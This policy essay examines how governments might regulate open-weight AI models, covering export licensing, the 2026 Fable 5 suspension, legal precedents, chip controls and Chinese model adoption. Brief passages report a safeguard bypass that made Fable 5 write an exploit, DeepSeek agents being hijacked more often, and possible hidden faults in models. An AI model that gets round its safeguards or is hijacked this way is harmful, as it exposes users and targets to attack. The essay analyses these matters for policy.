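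A government could require computer makers to install software that searches for banned weights. The scanner would have to recognize compressed and altered copies, work on encrypted disks and resist removal by the computer's owner, who can usually install a different operating system. Even if it wrongly flagged only one computer in a thousand, a search of 200 million computers would leave investigators with 200,000 false alarms to resolve.

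Finding the file would still not reveal what its owner intends. If ten million people kept a banned model and 100 of them were planning a serious crime, inspecting everyone at $50 each would cost $500 million, or $5 million per planner, and inspectors might be unable to tell the planners from everyone else. These numbers are invented, but the cost per planner stays high whenever nearly all users are harmless. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a home computer, so a compulsory scanner would also face a serious constitutional challenge.

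Even employers, who own the machines and can legally monitor them, struggle to enforce bans on AI tools. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The paper concludes that a ban without a supervised alternative pushes people into channels nobody oversees. Its evidence is at most suggestive, because the survey covered public online tools, the 69% figure combines suspected and proven use, and much of the other evidence concerns smuggled chips. Since employees who break a workplace ban have little reason to fear prison, a criminal ban on possession would probably deter more people, though mostly people who posed no danger.

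### A closed model withdrawn within hours

The US government showed in June 2026 how much more it can do while a company still holds the weights. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a government letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ordering the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

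In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic trained a new classifier to screen requests and says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Every user got the new safeguard at once because every request passed through Anthropic's systems.

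The order reached other companies' products in the same way, though a product built on downloaded weights would have kept working. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for internal tools and automated agents that might have been using the suspended models without anyone noticing, since some products switch to the newest model automatically.

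Even with this much control, the government could not exclude foreign nationals alone, as it had wanted. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. A rule about who may use an open-weight model would be even harder to apply, because no company controls access to the model.

The suspension may also have protected very little. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the same exploit. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, which published the weights of K2.6 and K3. If other models could do the same work, the order mainly denied that ability to Anthropic's customers. No letter to an American company could have withdrawn a published Kimi model.

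The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but never so broadly. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to.

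Such speed is useful in an emergency, but the order's legality is uncertain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that Commerce exceeded its powers. It is unsettled, according to Harvard Law Review, whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad. A download is closer to an ordinary export, because the file itself crosses the border. Even so, Commerce chose not to cover published weights in its first export rule for AI models.

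### The export rule that left out published weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a category for model weights, 4E091. A company would need a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the category did not cover weights freely available to the public.

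The bureau excluded published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks. The exclusion also fitted older export law, which generally does not control information that anyone can obtain. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* adds a practical reason, that nobody can contain the spread of weights after publication. This is convincing for files already online, but it does not justify letting a developer publish new ones, since before publication there is still a single company to license.

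The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, on the theory that nobody would steal a weaker model. A company therefore had to compare its closed model with open-weight ones to learn whether it needed a license, which National Law Review suggests could be difficult. Each stronger open-weight release would have freed more closed models from control. One developer's decision to publish could have weakened the rule for its competitors, including in countries the rule was meant to keep out.

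In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department was still not enforcing the category for weights in mid-2026. So when the department wanted to control a model that June, it used a letter to one company instead of a public rule with a stated threshold.

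### What happened with encryption

The US government had tried to control published files before. In the early 1990s, export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. The US Customs Service began a criminal investigation in 1993. Prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or explaining their decision, so no court decided whether posting the program had been illegal.

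PGP's supporters also found a way around the rule. Export law did not restrict printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed edition of a later version and produced a working program. Modern models are too large for this to be practical. At one character per 4-bit weight and 5,000 characters per page, Qwen3.8-27B would fill 5.4 million pages.

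Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules after the State Department told him he needed a license to publish an encryption method and its source code. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal trial judge ruled that source code is speech. In May 1999, two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants could wait indefinitely, and courts could not properly review a refusal.

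This decision is a weak precedent because the appeals court withdrew it that September to rehear the case with more judges. In January 2000, the government loosened the export rules to let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the authorities. The larger panel never ruled, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

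*The Open-Weight Paradox* takes the encryption controls as proof that restricting copiable software fails. The controls did fail to keep PGP from individuals, but they had more effect on companies, which for years sold foreign customers deliberately weakened products. Some of that weakened encryption was still in use in 2015, and researchers could exploit it. A license for weights would probably have a similarly uneven effect, binding companies that sell products much more than private individuals who share files.

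Weights are also easier to regulate than encryption in one respect. A competent programmer anywhere could write a strong encryption program from public mathematics, but few organizations can afford to develop a leading AI model. Preventing one publication can therefore delay access for everyone else.

### What happened with printable guns

In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. A few days later the State Department told the group to remove them, citing the export rules for weapons. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed available on file-sharing sites.

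Defense Distributed sued and asked the court to suspend the rule while the case continued. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that waiting would cause the group some delay if it eventually won, whereas files published during the case would remain available permanently even if it lost. A government could use the same reasoning to keep an open-weight model blocked during a lawsuit, which matters for bills that send the dispute to a judge.

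The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. Several states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the change the day before the group planned to post its files. In 2020 the government moved most such files to the Commerce Department's control. Commerce's rule requires a license to post a file online if a printer or machine tool can use it more or less directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. An appeals court let the transfer stand in 2021 because it found that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the move, so the ruling did not settle the free-speech question either.

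The 2020 rule is the closest existing model for a license on published weights. It shows that Commerce can make an exception to the principle that published information is free of export control. The rule applies to files that make a machine do something, but not to books and articles that explain how guns work. A rule for weights could similarly apply only to models that have shown a specified dangerous skill. But Commerce has never had to use the rule for gun files to recover the copies downloaded in 2013, and it couldn't do so.

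### Whether weights are speech

No American appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights. The argument for protection is that researchers exchange weights to communicate results, and that a developer's choices about training data shape the model's output. The argument against it is that weights differ from the source code in *Bernstein*, where the judges stressed that programmers read code to understand each other's ideas. Nobody reads the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model that way, and a training program set their values.

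A court could accept that weights are speech and still allow restrictions on them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs as speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it. The judges applied a less demanding test because they considered the order aimed at what the program did rather than what it expressed. A license that depends on whether a model can carry out a cyberattack has a good chance of getting the same treatment, while one that depends on the model's political answers would have very little chance.

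A licensing law could reduce the legal risk by including the procedural protections that the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide within a short fixed period, the government had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to review the decision promptly. The refusals described in the previous section would need written reasons anyway. Adding the *Freedman* protections would take the regulator more time, but a court would be less likely to strike down the whole system the first time a developer sued.

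### Controls built into chips

If model files are too easy to copy, the state could try to control the machines that run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, suggests building on FlexHEG, a proposal to add a tamper-resistant security processor to each AI chip. The processor would record how the chip is used and could prove certain facts about that use, such as the amount of computation in a training run, without revealing the data or the model. It could also enforce rules that an authority updates later.

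The paper suggests three rules to begin with:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of compute.
2. Models trained with still more compute, roughly those at the frontier, run only on approved installations, so that nobody can make unauthorized copies.
3. Chips report to an authority at regular intervals, and those that don't report lose some of their capability.

Santana Gomes designed these rules mainly for data centers, and they work poorly for home computers. The first rule would miss the changes that matter most, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary computing. The second conflicts with the idea of open weights, because a file that runs only on approved installations can't be used and changed by anyone who wants to. It also couldn't restrict weights that people have already downloaded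 in readable form, unless every chip were built to block unrecognized models. The third would require gaming cards and phones to report to an authority or slow down.

The paper acknowledges that older chips would remain outside the rules for years. It compares this to the phase-out of leaded gasoline and of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, when governments tolerated old equipment but held new production to stricter standards. The comparison holds for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of recent chips, but not for running a model on a single graphics card. If owners replaced a fifth of their machines each year, about a third of today's would still be in use after five years, and any of them with enough memory could run a restricted model.

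For computers without a network connection, Santana Gomes proposes permits that the chip checks locally and that expire unless the owner renews them. This would be reasonable for a military data center that inspectors can visit, but a household's laptop could lose performance because someone forgot to renew its permit or the authority refused to. Santana Gomes takes seriously the danger that governments would use such controls against competitors or political opponents. The proposed remedies include requiring several parties to approve each restriction, public logs, independent audits and rules that lapse unless renewed. Santana Gomes also considers getting chipmakers to adopt the technology a bigger obstacle than building it.

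Existing hardware could support a more modest arrangement. Many processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the rest of the machine can't read. A developer could send users an encrypted model that runs only there. The paper describes a research system, DistilLock, that keeps a company's model in such an area on the user's device. The main difficulty is speed, because most protected areas are part of the central processor. In one set of tests the paper cites, graphics chips ran DeepSeek models 12 times as fast on average.

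If a model fails its test for publication, a useful compromise could be to let people run it on their own machines while the developer keeps the weights hidden and can let the permission expire. Users would keep their data at home and work offline, but they would lose most of the freedom to study and alter the model. If one skilled person extracted the weights from one machine, everybody could have them.

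### Punishing harmful use

The alternative is to leave the file unrestricted and punish people who use it to commit crimes. Laws against fraud, hacking and making biological weapons already apply whether or not the offender used an AI model. The state needs to search only the machines of people it has reason to suspect, and it doesn't have to decide which models are dangerous. The Drupal essay compares this to driving: carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need a permit and are held responsible for driving drunk, and in many states a bar is also liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

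Laws against harmful uses of AI work best when the harm becomes visible and somebody can still limit it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not restrict image models on private computers, but it lets a victim get a picture taken down without knowing which model produced it, which a ban on the model would not do.

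Liability can also give companies a reason to be careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that a business that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. A company that strips a model's safeguards and sells the result could therefore be liable, even if the change used far too little compute to create duties under the AI Act. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so a hobbyist who uploads the same altered model for free probably isn't liable.

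Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught:

*expected penalty = chance of conviction × penalty*

If someone expects to gain $1 million from a fraud and has a 5% chance of conviction, the penalty must be equivalent to losing more than $20 million to outweigh the gain. Few people have that much money to lose, which is one reason the law also uses prison. Criminals who attack from countries that won't extradite them have a close to zero chance of conviction. Running the model at home also lowers the chance of conviction because no provider keeps a record of the conversations, but police can still trace the attack through payments, network records and seized devices.

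For most misuse, punishing the offender afterward works no worse than it does with other tools, and it burdens harmless users far less than a ban on possession would. It fails for harms that no penalty can repair. A person willing to die in an attack does not fear prison, and a court can't compensate the victims of an epidemic. A government can respond by making it a crime to prepare such an attack, with or without a model, and by concentrating its licensing effort on the period before publication. The Drupal essay would allow a government to block a release only on clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition is hard to meet if people can get an equally capable model from another country.

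## Dealing with developers and models abroad

Opponents of licensing often warn that strict rules will help China by pushing developers to countries with weaker rules and users to foreign models. Either could happen without the other. A country could keep all its developers while its companies adopt models from abroad, or it could lose a developer and still be that developer's biggest market.

### Whether strict rules drive developers away

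Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a place with weaker rules, or buying its product from there. A developer gains by moving if:

*cost of complying + cost of delay > cost of moving + income lost by leaving*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a license would cost each of two developers $120 million a year, mostly through delayed releases, and that moving abroad would cost each $40 million a year plus its sales in the country. The first sells $800 million of services a year there, so it stays. The second gives its weights away and earns only $50 million a year there, so leaving saves it $30 million a year. Publishers of open weights generally have less to lose by moving than sellers of closed models, because people in the country they left can still download the weights.

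If a licensing law covers only models developed inside the country, a developer can avoid it by moving abroad and still sell to customers in that country. The EU's AI Act covers every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so a developer that moves is still covered unless it also gives up its European customers.

Much of the research on this question concerns pollution rules, which economists have long suspected of driving factories abroad. In 1995 Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the American evidence and found little sign of a large effect. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reached a similar conclusion in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). Strict rules shifted some trade, jobs and plants in the short run, mostly in heavily polluting industries, but other factors had more influence on where companies located.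 *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), by Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier, partly explains why. The industries with the highest pollution costs also tended to be the hardest to relocate.

Computing can move abroad quickly when it needs little besides machines and electricity. When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, its share of the world's mining fell from over 40% in May to almost nothing in July, according to estimates by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, while the American share doubled to about a third between April and August. Some miners stayed in China and hid, and by January 2022 the country's share was back to about a fifth. An AI developer is harder to move because it also needs scarce chips, specialized staff and usually customers.

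A developer can, however, use computers abroad without relocating. US rules kept Chinese developers from buying the best chips, so some rented them in data centers in other countries. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026. A licensing law that applied only to training within the country would have the same loophole.

Few AI companies have moved outright. The Chinese startup Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but it built agents on other companies' models and seems to have wanted American investment and technology more than lighter safety rules.

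In the best-known AI case, Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its coming image-reading models in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The copyright license for Llama 3.2, published that September, gave people and companies based in the EU rights to the text-only versions but not the image-reading ones. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025. The dispute was mainly about data protection, since the Irish regulator had asked Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts, so we can learn little from it about safety testing. It does show that withholding open weights affects users who follow the license. European companies that did so went without the models, while a European who ignored the terms could run a copy that somebody else had uploaded.

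### What keeps developers in place

American developers would give up a lot by moving abroad. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* reports that the EU hosts 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%. It also reports that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineer vacancy, and that the EU received 6% of global AI startup funding in the first half of 2024. A developer that moved to China instead would lose legal access to the best American chips.

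These figures describe Europe and are less informative about places such as the Gulf states, which have money and are building data centers. They also favor only the United States, which can probably impose a fairly strict license without losing a leading developer. A small country that did the same would risk developers withholding their models, as Meta did.

### When strict rules spread

Strict rules sometimes spread instead of driving companies away. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes how carmakers came to build to California's emission standards because they could not afford to lose its market, and how other states then adopted the same standards. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions for this. The market must be large, the regulator capable and the rules strict. The target of the rules must be unable to leave, as consumers are, and companies must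 find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for the strict market.

A model partly fits the last condition. Training is expensive, so a developer that must filter its training data for one country will usually do so for all of them. But a copyright license can exclude a country at almost no cost, as Meta has done. Rules that change the model itself are therefore more likely to spread than rules about paperwork or liability, if the developer wants the market enough to comply.

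Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, while Meta refused. On a smaller scale, rules have also spread between legislatures, as when New York adopted California's definitions. None of this gets a developer to comply if it gives its weights away and expects no income from the market with strict rules.

### Whether China's rules are weaker

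China already requires something close to a license for public AI services. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Under a technical standard, providers should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about political content. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services. China is stricter here than the United States, where nobody needs federal permission to launch a chatbot.

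The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and development that does not reach that public, and they do not regulate the publication of weights itself. A developer can publish a model for foreigners without filing, provided it does not offer a service to the public in mainland China. China also appears to have no general requirement that developers test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before publishing its weights.

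That may change under the draft export rules that Shivam described in October. According to the December Gulf News article *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, the proposed controls would apply to Chinese AI tools trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking.

| Act | United States (federal) | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a chatbot | No permission needed | No permission needed, but duties for the model's developer | Assessment and filing first, if the service could influence public opinion |
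| Publishing weights | No permission needed | No permission needed | No general requirement; draft export rules would add one for some models |
| Testing for dangerous skills before publication | Voluntary, and open-weight models are outside the scheme | Required above the systemic-risk line | No general requirement apparent |

China's rules are stricter than American ones for public services and about as strict for publishing weights, though they may become stricter there too. If the United States required a license to publish weights, its rules for publication would become stricter than China's. China could narrow or even reverse that gap by adopting its export rules, though Chinese officials would probably base their decisions on strategy as well as safety.

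Export approval would also weaken a common argument against an American license, that users would just download the Chinese equivalent. The strongest new Chinese models might no longer be available, although older ones would be. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concludes that government support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but is not the only cause, and that this support is not guaranteed to continue.

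### Kimi K3 and Washington's reaction

The claim that users will switch to foreign models became urgent in Washington when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Companies had already begun to move from premium American models to cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Kimi K3 was free to download and came close to the leading closed models on many tests.

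On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of copying American models. Two days later, the technology companies published their letter against restrictions. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported that the companies warned restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems. In the last week of July, two House committees investigating the use of Chinese models wrote to the delivery company DoorDash, as the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) and the committees' letter show.

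The August framework left out open models, but Axios reports that the administration has considered other measures, including an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It has also considered adding the developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign companies and issuing an official advisory against using Chinese models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more worried about a closed-model oligopoly than about Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought leaving open models out of the framework could help Chinese developers.

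### How many Americans use Chinese models

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of competing models. The Manhattan Institute gives OpenRouter's figures up to April 2026. Uren (2026) gives one for August in writing about the House committees' final report.

| Period | Share of tokens on OpenRouter | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
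| Late 2024 | 1.2% | Chinese open-weight models |
| Peaks in 2025 | Nearly 30% | Chinese open-weight models |
| April 2026 | Over 45% | All models from Chinese developers |
| August 2026 | 60% | Open-weight models from any country, American requests only |

Changing definitions cannot account for a rise this large, but the last two rows do not show an increase from 45% to 60%. Uren writes that most of the August requests to open-weight models went to Chinese ones, so Chinese open-weight models received between 30% and 60% of American requests.

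Shares of tokens also exaggerate shares of spending. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. If every closed model did, open-weight models with 60% of the tokens would earn:

*60 ÷ (60 + 40 × 30) ≈ 5% of the money*

If closed models cost five times as much, the figure would be 23%. Part of the token count comes from software agents, which use far more tokens than a person chatting. A developer may well choose a cheap model for an agent's routine steps and an expensive one for the hard parts.

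OpenRouter's customers are not typical either, because they are developers who want to switch easily between models. Its data leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. Nobody knows which omission is larger, but the House committees emphasize only the second and warn that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

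Download counts partly measure private use. On Hugging Face, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute. Users had published 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. But one downloaded copy may serve a million customers or go unused, automated systems may download the same file many times, and a derived model may be only a compressed copy of the original.

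### Whether regulation caused the shift

These figures don't show that regulation made anyone switch. Chinese developers' share of OpenRouter's tokens had reached 45% by April 2026, when no federal law required permission for a model and the government had not yet suspended Anthropic's models. Chinese models have also spread in other countries. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Singapore's national AI program builds on Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa.

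Price and freedom of use explain more. The Manhattan Institute finds that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion weights have permissive copyright licenses, compared with 29% of American ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open weights bring in users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users.

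The suspension of Anthropic's models in June may have led some users to adopt Chinese open-weight models. In an August letter, senators argue that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" increases the incentive to do so (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). This is plausible, because a company that lost its model overnight has a reason to want one that nobody can switch off. OpenRouter could test the argument by checking where requests for the suspended models went during the 18-day suspension. If most went to OpenAI or Google, the senators' argument would look weak.

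A license could still cause such a shift. If the regulator refused to license an American open-weight model, companies that need to run a model on their own machines could not switch to a closed one, so they would be left with older models or foreign ones. The effect would depend on how many models the regulator refused and how long it took to approve the rest.

### The House investigation

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, both chaired by Republicans, began a joint investigation in April. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that the committees asked two companies about their choice of models and their contacts with Chinese developers. The committees also questioned DoorDash before publishing their findings on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report*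 (2026), adds that the committees examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

Airbnb built a customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, which its chief executive called "fast and cheap". The company told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" compared with open-weight ones.

**Anysphere**, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and disclosed this only after the release. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the company has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops its own models, so it also has a commercial reason to drop the Chinese ones.

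Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. The company told the committees that it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted and checks the files with cryptographic fingerprints. A fingerprint confirms that nobody has altered a file since its developer published it, but not that the original was safe.

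The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) conclude that cost, customization and near-frontier performance are driving adoption of Chinese models, and that no American open-weight model competes on price and performance. Regulation is not among the causes they identify. The committees also picked three companies because they use Chinese models, so these examples can't show how common such use is. The committees partly acknowledge this when they call the use hard to track.

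The committees compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. Models may be harder to remove than the equipment was, because companies adapt and rename them. The comparison is weaker on dependence, because a downloaded model keeps working without its developer and can run on a machine with no connection to China. Users can still lose access to later versions. The committees note that some new Chinese copyright licenses make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

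### Banning government or business use

Bans on use protect the organizations that obey them. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) on 1 October. According to MeriTalk, it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. An order made public the same month already keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems. The House committees want to extend such bans to cover all Chinese models, and to apply them to federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

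The security case for a government ban is reasonable but not conclusive. The Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's 2025 evaluation, in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on American ones. That matters to an agency whose software reads untrusted emails. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open weights do not explain the difference. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden weakness in any model, although testers might miss one. Uren thinks the committees are vague about the specific risks, and observes that any company should guard against hidden faults wherever a model comes from.

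A ban also requires agencies to know what their software contains. Cursor's customers could not have known at first that Composer 2 came from Kimi. The committees' 12 proposals include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). An agency could enforce this through contracts, as it does with other supplies, without inspecting private computers.

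A ban on business use would cost much more and protect less. Companies in many sectors would lose the savings that, Dille reports, the Business Software Alliance cited in its December appeal to lawmakers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, Dario Amodei accepts that barring American companies from Chinese open-weight models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals. They can download the same files and have no reason to obey the ban. The committees themselves describe an attacker who broke into several banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in September and October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring the banks from using DeepSeek would not have protected them from this attack.

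Putting a developer on the Entity List has a similar weakness, because it does not take the weights off the internet. The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, and someone who downloads a file sends the company almost nothing. Axios describes listing as effectively cutting off American access, but Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 in July. Listing can still discourage cautious companies and limit a developer's supplies.

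### Chip controls

Chip controls affect foreign developers before they have a model to publish. A developer with fewer advanced chips trains smaller models, trains them more slowly or has less capacity left for experiments. Gulf News reports that the latest American restrictions have slowed the development of some Chinese models. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to replace American suppliers. The newspaper also reports that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips and DeepSeek is training its next one on Huawei's.

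Enforcement has been inconsistent. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments of the H200, the main chip concerned. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes testimony that Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested edits to the conditions for such sales. Jensen Huang told Congress in December that he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

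Members of Congress want to add stricter rules to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Amodei supports three such bills, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

Chip controls are better suited to the largest models than to those that run at home. Training a model with 27 billion weights takes about 3.3 million hours on H100 chips, under the assumptions used earlier. Five thousand chips could finish in four weeks, and a smuggling network could plausibly supply that many. The controls could still slow the development of small models indirectly, by delaying the large ones that developers distill into them. The controls have no effect on weights already published.

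### Action against large-scale distillation

The dispute over distillation is about copying from closed models without permission. The House committees cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Kratsios said on 22 July that Moonshot "may have" run a covert platform for this purpose. The Manhattan Institute reports his accusation more firmly, saying he claimed that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3.

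The dates limit how much Fable 5 can have contributed to Kimi K3. It had been available for only three days in June and about two weeks in July before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, which can matter a lot for programming and agent work, but the main training run must have relied on other material. That material may have included answers from earlier American models.

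Closed developers can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting unusual use and hiding the model's full reasoning. But copying can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Another developer that wants a billion tokens of answers could collect a million through each of 1,000 accounts, and a programmer's agent could use that many in ordinary work. Limits strict enough to catch most of the copying would also restrict some honest customers.

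The law also has to separate copying from normal practice. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarizes the July letter's position that training on another model's outputs is a common technique and that lawmakers should address unlawful conduct with narrow rules. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter, and companies that build open-weight models have an interest in keeping the technique legal. The House committees draw a similar distinction and go further, proposing to give American open-weight developers lawful access to frontier models for training. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against this.

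Stopping unauthorized distillation might lengthen the lag, but people could still train a small model on the answers of Kimi K3 or another open-weight model, because that copying happens on their own machines.

### Supporting domestic open models

American open-weight models address the reasons companies give for choosing Chinese ones. The House committees recommend a national program with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and the federal government as a guaranteed first customer. A bill before Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

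The United States has open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab, but Uren considers them weaker than the Chinese ones. Nvidia announced another family, Nemotron 4, in early December and claims it has frontier-level accuracy, though Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* notes that nobody had yet benchmarked it against the leading open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute thinks part of the problem is that companies cannot plan around occasional American releases, so its safe harbor would tie the antitrust exemption to a regular release schedule.

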